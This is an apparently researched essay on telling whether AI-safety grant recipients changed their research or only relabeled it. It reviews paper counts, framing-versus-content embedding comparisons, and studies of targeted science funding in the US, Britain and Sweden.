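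The robustness rule depends on the kind of model studied, not on how researchers describe their work. The count can therefore rise a lot when researchers switch from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots, even if they describe their work the same way.

### What the narrower count found

The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the increase came after 2023, with the count going from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

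Three subfields made up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (761), alignment training (398), and red-teaming (422), which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Research on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risks totaled 28 papers, or 1.3%.

Silva and Oduro conclude from this that published safety research hardly addresses the catastrophes cited in public arguments for the field. That seems too strong, because they left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where some of the missing research probably appeared. Each paper also had only one primary subfield, so a control paper that relied on a red team might have been counted as red-teaming.

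The split suggests where relabeled work might be found. Few people would have studied scheming models before they were worried about alignment, so there isn't much older research on scheming to relabel. But interpretability has a long history in ordinary machine learning, and "alignment training" can mean routine RLHF. A new label would therefore be easiest to adopt in the largest subfields.

### How central is the safety motive?

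Silva and Oduro had a language model from a different family repeat their classification on samples of papers. The two models agreed very well on which papers to keep at the first stage, but much less at the second, where a paper stayed in only if safety or ethics was central enough to it. This second judgment is the most relevant to relabeling.

On that judgment the models gave the same answer for 85% of papers. But most papers passed, so the models would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

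κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models scored 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.61. They agreed 85% of the time, which implies chance agreement of about 72%, so their agreement was a little less than halfway between chance and perfect.

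Two results give the label some support. Kappa falls sharply when one answer is much more common than the other, and Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to this, was 0.79. One of the researchers also reviewed the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's own model on 29. But this was only one person applying the study's own definitions. The figures also combine safety papers with ethics papers, so an outsider can't tell how reliable the judgment was for safety alone.

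The size of the reported growth depends heavily on where the boundary is drawn. Silva and Oduro say that the share of papers in the first-stage safety class was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year. The first-stage share therefore rose about fourfold, from roughly 2% in 2020 to 8% in 2025, while the final share rose thirteenfold.

The same arithmetic implies that about a quarter of the candidates passed the second stage in 2020, and around four fifths in 2025. Silva and Oduro say that safety research became more committed to safety as it grew. That may be true, but the model assessed commitment from titles and abstracts, so the pass rate would also have risen if authors had learned to mention a safety motive in the abstract.

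### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro also compared their first-stage classes with the labels that Roytburg and Miller had given to many of the same papers. Silva and Oduro's ethics class included 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics.

Silva and Oduro often disagreed with Roytburg and Miller about which papers were safety research. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% as safety. They classified 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Some of the general machine learning papers used safety words in a different sense, such as "conservative" in reinforcement learning.

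Neither definition is wrong, and Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer the broader one can add the reliability class to safety. The narrower definition is more useful for studying relabeling because it keeps ordinary reliability research in a separate class. If robustness already counts as safety, a robustness researcher who begins to talk about safety doesn't appear to have changed categories.

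### Safety work without the label

These counts can also leave out research that helps with alignment but that its authors never describe that way. In the forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a PhD student who posts as "technicalities" tried to estimate how much of this research exists. The post seems to date from July 2020, since the forum's list of prize winners for that month links to it.

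It responded to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that supported much of the early work on alignment. They often argued that AI safety was badly neglected, and one organization had estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on it. technicalities thought such figures were too low because they left out academics in neighboring areas who were doing "de facto" safety work. Robustness research is the standard example, because a system that noise easily breaks is both less safe and less capable.

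The post estimates the relevant share of academic AI research, SR, with this formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, and CS is the fraction of that work that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share that goes directly into short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. The post multiplies the result by the number of academics working on AI, which it estimates at 84,000 to 103,000. It then assumes that a unit of this work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the long-term problem.

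If SR were 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 840 to 1,030 academics would be doing relevant work. After the discount, they would be equivalent to about 170 to 210 people working on the problem directly, which is more than the 2017 estimate of the whole field. But SL multiplies both parts of the formula, so the answer is zero if short-term safety research contributes nothing to the long-term problem. technicalities acknowledged this, described the estimates as rough and warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs.

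Commenters mostly objected to the discount. One thought that alignment probably needs "really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else were unlikely to solve its core problems. They guessed that researchers connected to effective altruism did about 70% of the work by value, which would require a discount much larger than 80%. They also noted that the post listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, and they named two from effective altruism in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. technicalities replied that the nine were only examples they had happened to come across. Another commenter said that nobody would stop calling animal welfare neglected because many academics study animals.

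The post has the opposite bias from a keyword search, since it counts people as contributing to safety whether or not they say so. If a robustness lab started to call itself a safety lab, a keyword count would go up, but the post's estimate wouldn't change, because the lab's researchers would already be in its de facto total. Comparing the two kinds of count over time would be very useful, but nobody has measured the quantities in the post's formula, and technicalities had to guess them.

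### What growth can mean

A rise in safety papers can have at least four causes, and several of them are probably at work at once.

New researchers may account for the rise in safety papers. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. If safety had kept its share, the number of safety papers would have grown from 34 to about 99. It grew to 1,282, so the growth of the conferences explains only a small part of the rise. New researchers could still explain much more of it if they were especially likely to choose safety.

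Existing researchers may have changed their questions, but the subfields' falling shares of safety papers are weak evidence of this, because a subfield can lose share without publishing fewer papers. Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, went from six of 34 safety papers in 2020 (17.6%) to about eight of 1,282 in 2025 (0.6%). Silva and Oduro say that it almost disappeared, but the theorists kept publishing at about the same rate while the rest of the field grew. Research on understanding models also fell from 56% to 33% of safety papers, although it grew from 19 papers to more than 400.

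Researchers may have relabeled what they were already doing, which would raise any count that depends on the words in an abstract.

The definition of a safety paper may also have changed, or the field may have changed while the definition stayed the same. Silva and Oduro used the same rules for every year, but they classified attacks on language models as safety and attacks on image classifiers as reliability. When the field turned from images to language, some research on attacks would have moved from reliability to safety even if nobody had become more interested in safety.

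Better classifiers wouldn't separate these causes. A 2025 paper on making language models robust might mention loss of control in its abstract. Its author could be a new student, someone who recently left another line of research, or someone who has run the same kind of experiment for years and only lately started to mention loss of control. The abstract could be identical in all three cases, because the authors differ in what they did before. Comparing the framing with the full text and following the author over time would both help.

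Most existing datasets make it hard to follow an author's work over time. Roytburg and Miller recorded each paper's authors but kept only papers that passed their filters, so an author's earlier work is missing if it had no safety or ethics keywords. Silva and Oduro classified every paper, including those on ordinary reliability, and plan to release the data. Someone could add the authors' names and look for people whose papers moved from reliability to safety, but would have to read those papers to find out whether the experiments had changed too.

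## Comparing framing with technical content in the text of papers

Finding out whether a lab changed its experiments or only its vocabulary requires comparing the framing of its papers with their technical content. Researchers have done this by hand for papers on bias in language technology. Literature search software could do part of this work for many more papers, but it is weakest at comparing methods, the comparison that matters most here.

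### Coding motives and methods by hand

For *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues gathered all 146 papers they knew of on social bias in systems that process written language. They sorted each paper twice with the same categories, once by the harm that motivated it and once by the harm its technique could measure or reduce.

| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
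|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of resources or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other unfavorable treatment of a group in language | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between a system's behavior and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Another 20 papers were surveys or general frameworks. The columns add up to more than 146 because some papers fell into several categories.

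Thirty papers gave unfair allocation as a motive, such as a system that denies people credit because of their group, but only four had a technique for measuring or reducing it. About one paper in six paired an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, with a more distant one, usually that the stereotypes would later affect software that filters résumés. Many of these papers used the distant harm to justify their choice of experiment but never measured it. Similarly, an alignment paper can discuss models that seize power in its introduction but only test whether a chatbot contradicts itself.

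Twenty-three papers gave a vague motive or none, but every technique was specific enough to classify. A researcher could later add a new motive to such a paper without changing the experiment.

These counts can't show that anyone relabeled their work, because Blodgett and colleagues didn't follow researchers over time. People who had always studied bias may have mentioned hiring because it is an easy harm to explain. So a grant officer who finds a similar gap in an alignment paper can't conclude that its authors came from another field. The gap is much stronger evidence of relabeling if the same lab previously published the same experiment with a different introduction.

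Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked only at framing, but in more detail. They took 100 of the most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and noted which qualities the authors treated as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89% and novelty in 77%.

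They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a need in society. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no such need, 17% mentioned one without explaining the connection, 11% explained the connection to some extent, and 4% explained it rigorously. Two annotators who graded the same papers agreed fairly well, with a chance-corrected score of 0.60.

Robustness papers got low grades too. Two from 2019 didn't mention a societal need. One was by Dan Hendrycks, who later helped create the X-Risk Sheet, and two colleagues. The other, by Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues, offered a way to certify that a classifier resists attack. Influential robustness papers evidently didn't have to give a social reason for the work at the time, so a lab that now opens its papers with loss of control has probably changed its framing. But the older papers are poor evidence of what the researchers cared about,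 because they had little reason to mention it.

A coder could adapt both schemes to alignment by recording which danger the authors name, how carefully they connect it to the project, and which danger the experiment could detect. Ideally, different people would code the framing and the experiment. The person coding the experiment should get the paper without its title, abstract and introduction, since a persuasive introduction can affect how they read the experiment. Both would then code the lab's earlier papers in the same way, without knowing the dates.

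Comparing the full text of papers takes a lot of time. In *CSFCube* (Mysore, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2021), an expert judged how similar pairs of papers were, taking about five minutes per pair from the full text and 15 seconds from the abstracts. At those rates, comparing each of 20 papers from before a grant with each of 20 from after it (400 pairs) would take about 33 hours from the full text and less than two hours from the abstracts. The two kinds of rating matched for 73% of a small sample of 45 pairs.

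Birhane and colleagues also tried to automate their coding, with poor results for most values. They trained simple classifiers to recognize each value from the individual words in a sentence. The F1 score combines the share of flagged sentences that actually express the value with the share of sentences expressing the value that get flagged, and 1 is perfect. It was about 0.5 or lower for most values. It was above 0.75 for the value "accuracy" and a few others, mostly values that authors express with a small set of words. Current language models would presumably do better, but a change in vocabulary is probably still much easier to detect than a change in an argument.

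*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to abstracts from many areas of computer science. It left the question of whether researchers' stated values are related to who funds them for future work.

### Splitting papers into facets

To compare framing with content, a program first separates them by splitting each paper into facets, such as the problem, the method and the results. Mysore and colleagues used an existing program to label each sentence in a paper's abstract as background, objective, method or result, and corrected the labels by hand for the abstracts they used as search queries.

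Language models can now do this with whole papers. *GRAFT* (da Silva, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used one to read 11,359 papers on language processing and list about four short items each for every paper's problems, methods, results and contributions. Three people then rated 200 of these items from 1 to 5 on how well the paper supported them, and 96.5% scored at least 4.

So the model rarely produced false content, but an accurate summary can still repeat the authors' vocabulary. If a lab calls its old noise test "a test of alignment under distribution shift", the model may well copy the phrase into its list of methods.

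The standard facets also don't fully separate framing from content. Mysore and colleagues merged background with objective because the two were too similar to separate when judging whether papers were alike. Their background facet includes both the motivation for a project, which is framing, and its research question, which is content. The "contributions" in *GRAFT* have a similar problem, since authors can describe a contribution by what they did or by why it matters. Anyone looking for relabeling would need to write new instructions for sorting a paper's statements into framing and technical content.

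The program then turns each group into an embedding and averages the embeddings over a lab's papers from a few years before the grant, and again over its papers from a few years after. It compares two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

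### Signs that depend less on wording

A lab's references may be a better guide than its vocabulary. Bibliographic coupling is the number of references that two papers share, and it can also measure how much a lab's reading has changed. Long reference lists share more entries by chance, so it helps to divide by their size:

coupling = shared references / √(references before × references after)

If a lab cited 400 different works before a grant and 225 after it, and 90 appear in both lists, its coupling is 90 / √(400 × 225), or 0.30. Coupling falls over time for every lab because new papers cite new work, so it is useful only when compared with the coupling of similar labs.

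References can also be part of the framing. *Aspect-based Document Similarity for Research Papers* (Ostendorff, Ruas and colleagues, 2020) labels how two papers are related with the title of the section where a citation appears. In its collection of computational linguistics papers, 16,279 labels came from introductions and 12,600 from related-work sections, compared with 4,025 from experiments sections and 719 from methods sections. These figures are rough, because another 22,249 labels came from sections with other titles, and authors often give methods sections their own titles. Still, a lab could add a dozen alignment papers to its introduction and lower its coupling without changing anything else. It is better to compare the references in the methods and experiments sections, where authors cite the tools they used.

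Datasets and baselines, the existing methods that researchers compare with their own, are useful for the same reason. A lab that still tests on the same images and tries to beat the same three defenses is probably doing the same research, whatever the introductions to its papers are about. New datasets are weaker evidence of change, because a lab may switch to harder data only because its models already perform very well on the old data.

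For literature searches, da Silva and colleagues combined these kinds of evidence, weighting the similarity between facets at 0.75 and the citation signals at 0.25. For detecting relabeling, it seems better to keep them separate. If a lab's content embedding changes a lot while its references, datasets and baselines stay the same, the change probably reflects new wording.

### Can programs tell a method from a topic?

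This comparison works only if a program can tell when two papers share a method but not a topic. Mysore and colleagues built a test of this from 50 queries, each consisting of an abstract and one facet of it. For each query, annotators with research experience in computer science rated about 100 to 250 other papers from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (nearly identical). Many of the papers they rated on two facets were similar on only one, so people can separate facets at least to some extent.

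They find methods the hardest. The table gives the correlation between two annotators' rankings (1 means identical) before a third person settled their disagreements. The other columns show how well three programs ranked the papers, out of 100. SPECTER is a widely used model that learned from citations and gives each paper a single embedding. Mysore and colleagues also trained a version of it on computer science papers alone. SciFACE, from Oo's (2026) thesis *Beyond Single-Score Ranking*, uses separate models for background and method.

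| Facet | Agreement between annotators | SPECTER | SPECTER, computer science only | SciFACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.45 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| Method | 0.31 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 49.1 |
| Result | 0.42 | 56.7 | 60.4 | not covered |

Mysore and colleagues think the programs did best on background because background sentences are closely related to a paper's general topic. Comparing methods requires some understanding of how they work, and the programs failed, for example, to match "stacking", "bagging" and "ensemble strategy" as similar techniques. This is a serious weakness for detecting relabeling, because a program that relies mostly on topic would classify a lab that had changed only its stated topic as having changed its research.

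SPECTER is now an old model, and training for particular facets clearly helps. Oo had a small language model rate 5,891 pairs of papers separately for background and method, and used the ratings to train SciFACE. *Multi-Facet Blending for Faceted Query-by-Example Retrieval* (2024) generated about 40,000 training examples from only 1,017 abstracts. Oo reports that it did this by having a language model cut the abstracts into facets and recombine them, and that its best version also scored about 49 on method. In *UniFAR* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues found that even a recent embedding model with about eight billion parameters retrieved papers better when it had separate embeddings for background, method and result.

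Training an embedding on one aspect of papers, such as their methods, changes which papers it places close together. In *Specialized Document Embeddings for Aspect-based Similarity of Research Papers*, Ostendorff, Blume and colleagues (2022) used a site that labels machine learning papers by task, method and dataset to train a separate embedding for each. They then looked at the ten papers closest to a given one. With SPECTER, a general embedding for scientific papers, about 8% of these neighbors shared a method label with the original paper, compared with 41% for the embedding specialized for methods. The share also rose for tasks, from 23% to 57%, and for datasets, from 18% to 27%.

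In a separate check on the 50 closest papers, SPECTER's list and the method-specific list shared only 5% of their papers. Ostendorff and colleagues suspect this is because titles and abstracts emphasize tasks and datasets and include little about methods. A study of relabeling should therefore take technical content from the full text.

Even a correct match on method can be trivial. For a paper that used one neural network to generate training data for another, the specialized embedding returned papers on suicide and DNA, on classifying companies, and on a fast search technique. All of them had used the same program to draw a chart. Two papers by one lab could match this way and have nothing important in common.

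The *GRAFT* system reproduced the facet labels in its own graph of papers with a precision of 0.92. Da Silva and colleagues had built the graph from the same extracted facets and trained the system on it, so this precision is evidence that the system learned the graph well, but not that an expert would agree that two papers linked by method use similar methods.

Programs can separate method from topic well enough to help someone decide which labs to look at more closely, but their results don't seem good enough to decide a case on alone.

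### Measuring the two kinds of change

The designers of these systems wanted to help people find papers, though Mysore and colleagues suggested that similar tools could also trace how ideas spread or help match texts in studies of cause and effect. The two measures below apply the same techniques to relabeling, but they are a simple proposal and not an established test.

The first measure is how far a lab's framing moved toward alignment. Let F₀ and F₁ be the average embeddings of its framing before and after the grant, and let R be the average for a fixed set of earlier alignment papers:

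framing shift = cos(F₁, R) − cos(F₀, R)

The set has to be fixed and predate the grants. If it included recent papers, some of them might be relabeled robustness papers, and a robustness lab could then seem to move toward alignment even if its papers hadn't changed. Since alignment researchers would disagree about which papers belong in the set, it would be sensible to repeat the calculation with a broader set and a narrower one.

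The second measure is how far the content moved in any direction. With C₀ and C₁ as the average embeddings of the lab's content before and after:

content shift = 1 − cos(C₀, C₁)

Both numbers would probably be above zero even for a lab that had never heard of the grant, since every lab's work changes a little and the whole field may now talk more about safety. The last step is therefore to subtract the average values for a matched comparison group of labs without the funding. The content shift should be calculated for each comparison lab separately and then averaged, because averaging the labs' papers first would let shifts in different directions cancel out, hiding much of the change.

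In this invented example, labs A and B both win alignment grants. Each lab's framing similarity to the earlier alignment papers rises from 0.20 before the grant to 0.70 after it, a framing shift of 0.50.

| | Framing shift | Content shift | Excess framing shift | Excess content shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Lab B | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Comparison group | 0.10 | 0.11 | | |

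The two labs' introductions moved toward alignment by the same amount. Lab A's research changed about as much as that of labs without the grant, which suggests relabeling. Lab B's research changed much more, which suggests redirection. A lab would be a case of silent change if its framing changed slightly more than that of labs without the grant, but its content changed much more.

The two columns of excess values use different scales, so 0.40 being larger than 0.26 does not show that B's framing changed more than its research. Content shift measures how far a lab's content moved but not in which direction, so Lab B could have moved from image classifiers to medical scans and written about alignment in the introduction. To rule this out, one could measure whether B's content moved closer to that of the earlier alignment papers.

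There is no natural cutoff for a large content shift, but the spread within the comparison group gives some idea. A shift of 0.37 would be striking if the unfunded labs ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, but ordinary if several of them were above 0.40. A lab with only four or five papers on either side of the grant can get a high value by chance. Splitting its earlier papers into two random halves and calculating the shift between them would show how much of the number is noise.

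It would also help to test the method on cases where the answer is already known. Battard's six Irish nanotechnology teams would be good candidates, since he examined their interviews and publications. The content shift should be clearly higher for Alpha and Beta, which changed their work, than for the four teams that didn't. If the shift were highest for Delta, which used the word "nano" a lot but kept the same line of research, the method would be measuring vocabulary.

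### What could mislead the comparison

The new vocabulary could affect the content embedding. If lab A rewrote its methods sections in alignment terms, its content shift might rise from 0.12 to about 0.35, and it would look like lab B. One way to check is to rewrite the lab's old papers in alignment terms without changing any experiment, then run them through the same program. The content shift should be close to zero. If it is 0.25, lab B's excess of 0.26 can't be used as evidence of new research. A second test is to keep the wording and change the experiment, which should raise the content shift. Recombining facets, as in *Multi-Facet Blending*, would be an easy way to produce test papers of both kinds.

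A language model that compares methods directly can make a similar mistake. Oo found in early rounds that the model rated methods as too similar when two papers came from the same area of research. This error would make a lab that kept its topic but changed its methods appear unchanged. Oo checked 100 pairs by hand and fixed the problem by adding examples to the instructions. Even so, the final correlation between the model's ratings and a human's was 0.44 for methods and 0.61 for background. Others who use a language model this way would also benefit from checking a sample by hand.

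Field-wide changes are another difficulty. When machine learning turned from image classifiers to language models, almost any lab that followed would have had a large content shift. Subtracting the comparison group's shift removes this effect only if its labs switched at about the same time. If a safety grant let one lab afford language models two years before the others, that lab would have a large excess even if it kept asking the same question. The comparison labs should therefore have studied the same kinds of model before the grant. The calculation is also worth repeating with the names of models and datasets removed from the text. If most of the excess disappears, the lab mainly changed which models and datasets it used.

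The comparison group can also hide a change in framing if some of its labs applied for the same grants, were rejected, and kept the alignment vocabulary from their applications. Subtracting their shift would then make the funded lab's shift look smaller than it was, so it helps to report the original values next to the differences.

Promotional language could inflate the framing shift. Alignment papers often open with urgent claims about powerful systems, so an author who starts calling every problem "critical" and every system "increasingly powerful" may move closer to them without making any claim about alignment. Comparing the lab's introductions with equally dramatic ones from another field, such as medical AI, would help detect this. If the lab moved just as far toward those, it has become better at promoting its work in general. The grades that Birhane and colleagues used also help,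 because they separate authors who only mention a need from those who explain how their project would meet it.

Text that authors write or polish with a language model is harder to deal with, because the error could go in either direction. If the model gives every lab the same style, two labs may look more alike than they are. But if a lab began using one between the two periods, its research may seem to have changed when only its prose did. Using the same program to reduce all the papers, old and new, to short lists of plain statements should remove much of the style. To test this, one could have a language model rewrite a few of the older papers, extract the lists again and check that they haven't changed. The comparison labs' papers should come from the same years, so that their authors had access to the same tools.

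Finally, a small change in a paper's text can reflect a large change in the research. Suppose a lab working on unlearning used to check only the altered model's answers, and now adopts the severe test from Open Philanthropy's guide. The technique and data could stay the same, and the new test might take up two sentences of a twelve-page paper. The content shift would hardly change, although the lab now demands much stronger evidence of success.

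An embedding of the whole method is unlikely to detect this. Extracting the success criterion as a separate facet would help, but the surest check is for a person to read how each paper defines success and failure. For every paper, the reader can record what the researchers assume an attacker or a misbehaving model can do, what access it has, and what result would have counted as a failure. If these entries, the datasets and the baselines are all the same before and after the grant, the lab has very likely relabeled its work. If the entries differ, the lab has changed what it accepts as evidence, even if its content shift is as small as lab A's.

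## Following researchers before and after targeted grants

Economists and science policy researchers have followed thousands of grantees in other sciences, comparing their papers from before and after a grant, to learn whether funders can steer research. They studied targeted grants, where the funder sets the topic, and often compared them with open grants, where researchers propose their own. None of the four studies below set out to detect relabeling, and relabeled work would count as a change of direction under some of their measures.

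### What it costs to redirect a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most of its grants are open to any topic, but it also sets aside money, often $2 million to $3 million at a time, for calls for proposals on narrow topics such as brain tumors in children. Myers (2020) used these calls in *The Elasticity of Science* to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research topics.

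Myers measured how close each scientist's earlier papers were to the text of each call, using a method that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. For a call a and a paper b, the score is

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(term, a) × w(term, b)

The sum covers every term, and w is the term's weight in a document. The weight is higher when the term appears more often in that document and lower when the term is more common in general. Other things being equal, a shared term that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score. This makes sense for finding related articles, but a few well-chosen words can also raise the score a lot. If a robustness lab started to mention "scheming" in its abstracts, its papers would score as more similar to any call that used the word.

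The main analysis covered 20.2 million pairs of scientists and grant calls, and the scientist applied in about one of every 1,800. A call's similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected whether they applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

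Myers estimated that a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project that was one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. One standard deviation is a smaller change than it may sound. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine and next testing a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, both in monkeys.

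Other figures from this research measure different things. Before the article came out, Myers wrote in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their science by 30%, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grant types. *Building a New Research Field*, from New Things Under the Sun, gives the cost of attracting one more applicant, slightly further from the topic than those already applying, as a grant about 40% larger, or nearly half a million dollars over its lifetime.

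These results are some evidence against easy relabeling at the NIH. If new wording were enough to win a grant, scientists whose work was far from a call could have applied with little effort, and distance would have mattered much less. But the scientists who applied were mostly those already close to a call, and they might have needed to change only a few sentences.

Biomedical topics are also harder to fake than alignment. A scientist can't easily publish an abstract about brain tumors in children without having studied them. Alignment is partly an aim, so an author can connect it to an experiment on almost any model.

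### How long the change lasts

Myers needed to compare grant winners with otherwise similar losers to find out what winning a grant does. The way the NIH divides its budget made this possible. Reviewers score proposals by scientific area, but the money comes from separate institutes responsible for different diseases, so two equally good proposals can have different chances of success because of budget constraints.

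Grant winners published more than losing applicants, and their papers were more similar to the funding call. Myers found that both effects faded after four to five years. Some winners may have taken up the funder's topic and returned to their old one when the money ran out. But a lab that changed only its wording could produce the same rise and fall, because it would have little reason to keep using the funder's terms after the grant ended.

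In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (2024), Madsen and Nielsen instead compared two kinds of grant winners among 10,475 researchers in Britain who worked in physics, engineering or bioscience. They matched people who had won grants on topics set by the funding agency with similar people who had won grants for their own ideas. Because both groups had won grants, a difference between them can't come simply from having more money.

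*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites Madsen and Nielsen's study and Myers's as evidence that targeted funding can temporarily draw researchers away from their familiar areas. The results of an evaluation of alignment grants could therefore depend on its timing. Papers from the second year of a grant might show a clear change that had disappeared by the sixth.

### Rejected applicants in Sweden

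If a grant redirects research, applicants who win it should move toward the funder's topic more than those who don't. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, found no sign of this in Sweden.

They studied 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. The foundation is independent and nonprofit, so it resembles some alignment funders more than the NIH does. Several of the calls were in computing, including one on cybersecurity. The calls drew 1,234 applications from 931 people, and the foundation funded 152 of the applications.

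For each call, Mancuso and Broström also found scientists in Sweden who worked in the same subjects and could have applied but didn't. They matched applicants with these non-applicants on seniority, gender, publication record, several other characteristics, and how similar their papers had been to the call in each of the five years before it.

The similarity measure used only titles and abstracts. A program sorted the words in them into 200 topics, according to which words tend to appear together, and compared each paper's topics with those of the call. Mancuso and Broström averaged the scores of each scientist's papers over three-year windows, from five years before the call to five years after it. They then calculated

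extra shift = (applicants after − applicants before) − (others after − others before)

The table gives the results in standard deviations of similarity.

| Group | Compared with | Extra shift toward the call | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Non-applicants | 0.123 | 0.02 |
| All rejected applicants | Non-applicants | 0.116 | 0.02 |
| Rejected before outside review | Non-applicants | 0.118 | 0.03 |
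| Rejected after outside review | Non-applicants | 0.141 | 0.03 |
| Winners | All rejected applicants | −0.016 | 0.03 |

Applicants moved toward the call whether or not they won. The 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.04, so if winners moved further than losers, the difference was probably much smaller than the overall shift among applicants.

The shift among applicants was small too. If the scores followed a bell curve, 0.123 standard deviations would move a typical scientist from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. A grant officer judging a single application would also want to know how individuals changed, but the average is consistent with nearly everyone moving a little or with one applicant in eight moving a full standard deviation while the rest stayed where they were.

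Mancuso and Broström considered whether winners had written more papers on the funder's topic but diluted them with many others. They found no significant difference in the number of papers that winners and losers published. Winners also didn't seem to be publishing the relevant work late, since the shift among applicants leveled off about three years after the call, with no sign of a later rise. *Specialisation and experience* cites this research as further evidence of a temporary shift, but in the 2023 version the shift doesn't appear to fade within five years.

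They concluded that a targeted call works rather like a prize, which can influence people who compete for it and lose. They suggested that funders who accept this could monitor grantees less and be more tolerant of changes to their plans. That would be bad advice if the applicants had mostly changed their vocabulary, since monitoring is one of the few ways a funder could find out.

### Learning, selection or vocabulary

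Mancuso and Broström think rejected applicants moved toward the funder's topic because they learned something by applying. Applicants have to develop ideas that fit the call and often find new collaborators. After a rejection, they may get the money elsewhere or run a cheaper version of the project.

If this is right, applicants who put more effort into their proposals should move further. Mancuso and Broström tested this by assuming that proposals good enough for outside review had taken more work. Applicants who reached that stage and lost moved slightly further than those rejected earlier (0.141 compared with 0.118). But the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so it hardly counts as evidence.

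The applicants may also have been moving toward the topic already. Matching people on their published papers can't detect a half-finished project or a new interest. Mancuso and Broström expected few applicants to have had suitable work under way, because the calls were so specific. In the published version of their study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), they say that they haven't definitively separated the effect of the grants from the effect of selection.

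The timing of the shift could help show whether a call caused it. Papers that appear within a few months of a call were almost certainly under way before it. If those papers had already moved toward the topic, the call didn't cause the move. Three-year averages blur the timing, because papers from the year after a call count toward the score for the year of the call.

Mancuso and Broström didn't test whether applicants had only changed their vocabulary. An applicant spends weeks describing their research in the terms of the call, and might naturally reuse some of those paragraphs in the next proposal and then in the abstract of the next paper. Mancuso and Broström's program gives some protection against this because it groups words that appear in similar papers, so replacing one term with a common synonym shouldn't change the score much. Adding a new motive for the work could still raise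 the score.

The explanations make different predictions about evidence that the Swedish study didn't collect.

| Explanation | Abstracts after the call | Methods, datasets and references after the call | Unpublished work from before the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Closer to the topic | Closer to the topic | Mostly on the old topic |
| Selection | Closer to the topic | Closer to the topic | Already moving to the new topic |
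| Vocabulary | Closer to the topic | Little change | On the old topic |

Selection seems the simplest explanation of the Swedish results. If winners and losers were already heading the same way, it isn't surprising that the money made no visible difference. Learning could also explain why losers moved, but winners learned by applying too and then had money to act on it, so one might expect them to move further. The vocabulary explanation has a similar problem, since winners have to report to the funder and so have more reason to keep using its terms. But losers may have kept using those terms to apply elsewhere, and all three explanations could be true of different people.

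Vocabulary deserves more weight in alignment because existing work is easier to relabel. Someone who already tests language models for errors can describe the same tests as a study of deception, whereas new wording would do little to help a scientist answer a Swedish call on extracting metals from ore.

### Measures that depend less on wording

It is much easier to record who received a grant than to say what their research is about. Madsen's 2021 dissertation, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, which included an earlier version of the British study, calls fields and topics "vague constructs". Every study of redirection has to define them somehow, and the definition determines whether relabeling looks like a change.

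Similarity to the wording of a call is the riskiest choice, because a lab that relabels its work will usually score higher on it.

Topics built from citations depend less on wording. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) used them in a 2026 study of Norwegian and Swiss grants. Brady, Traag and colleagues had described the method at a conference in 2025, in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. A program groups papers into topics according to which papers cite one another. For each topic, the team compares how likely the lead researcher on a targeted grant was to publish on it before and after the award. It then compares these changes with those of researchers on open grants, because researchers also change topics without a targeted call.

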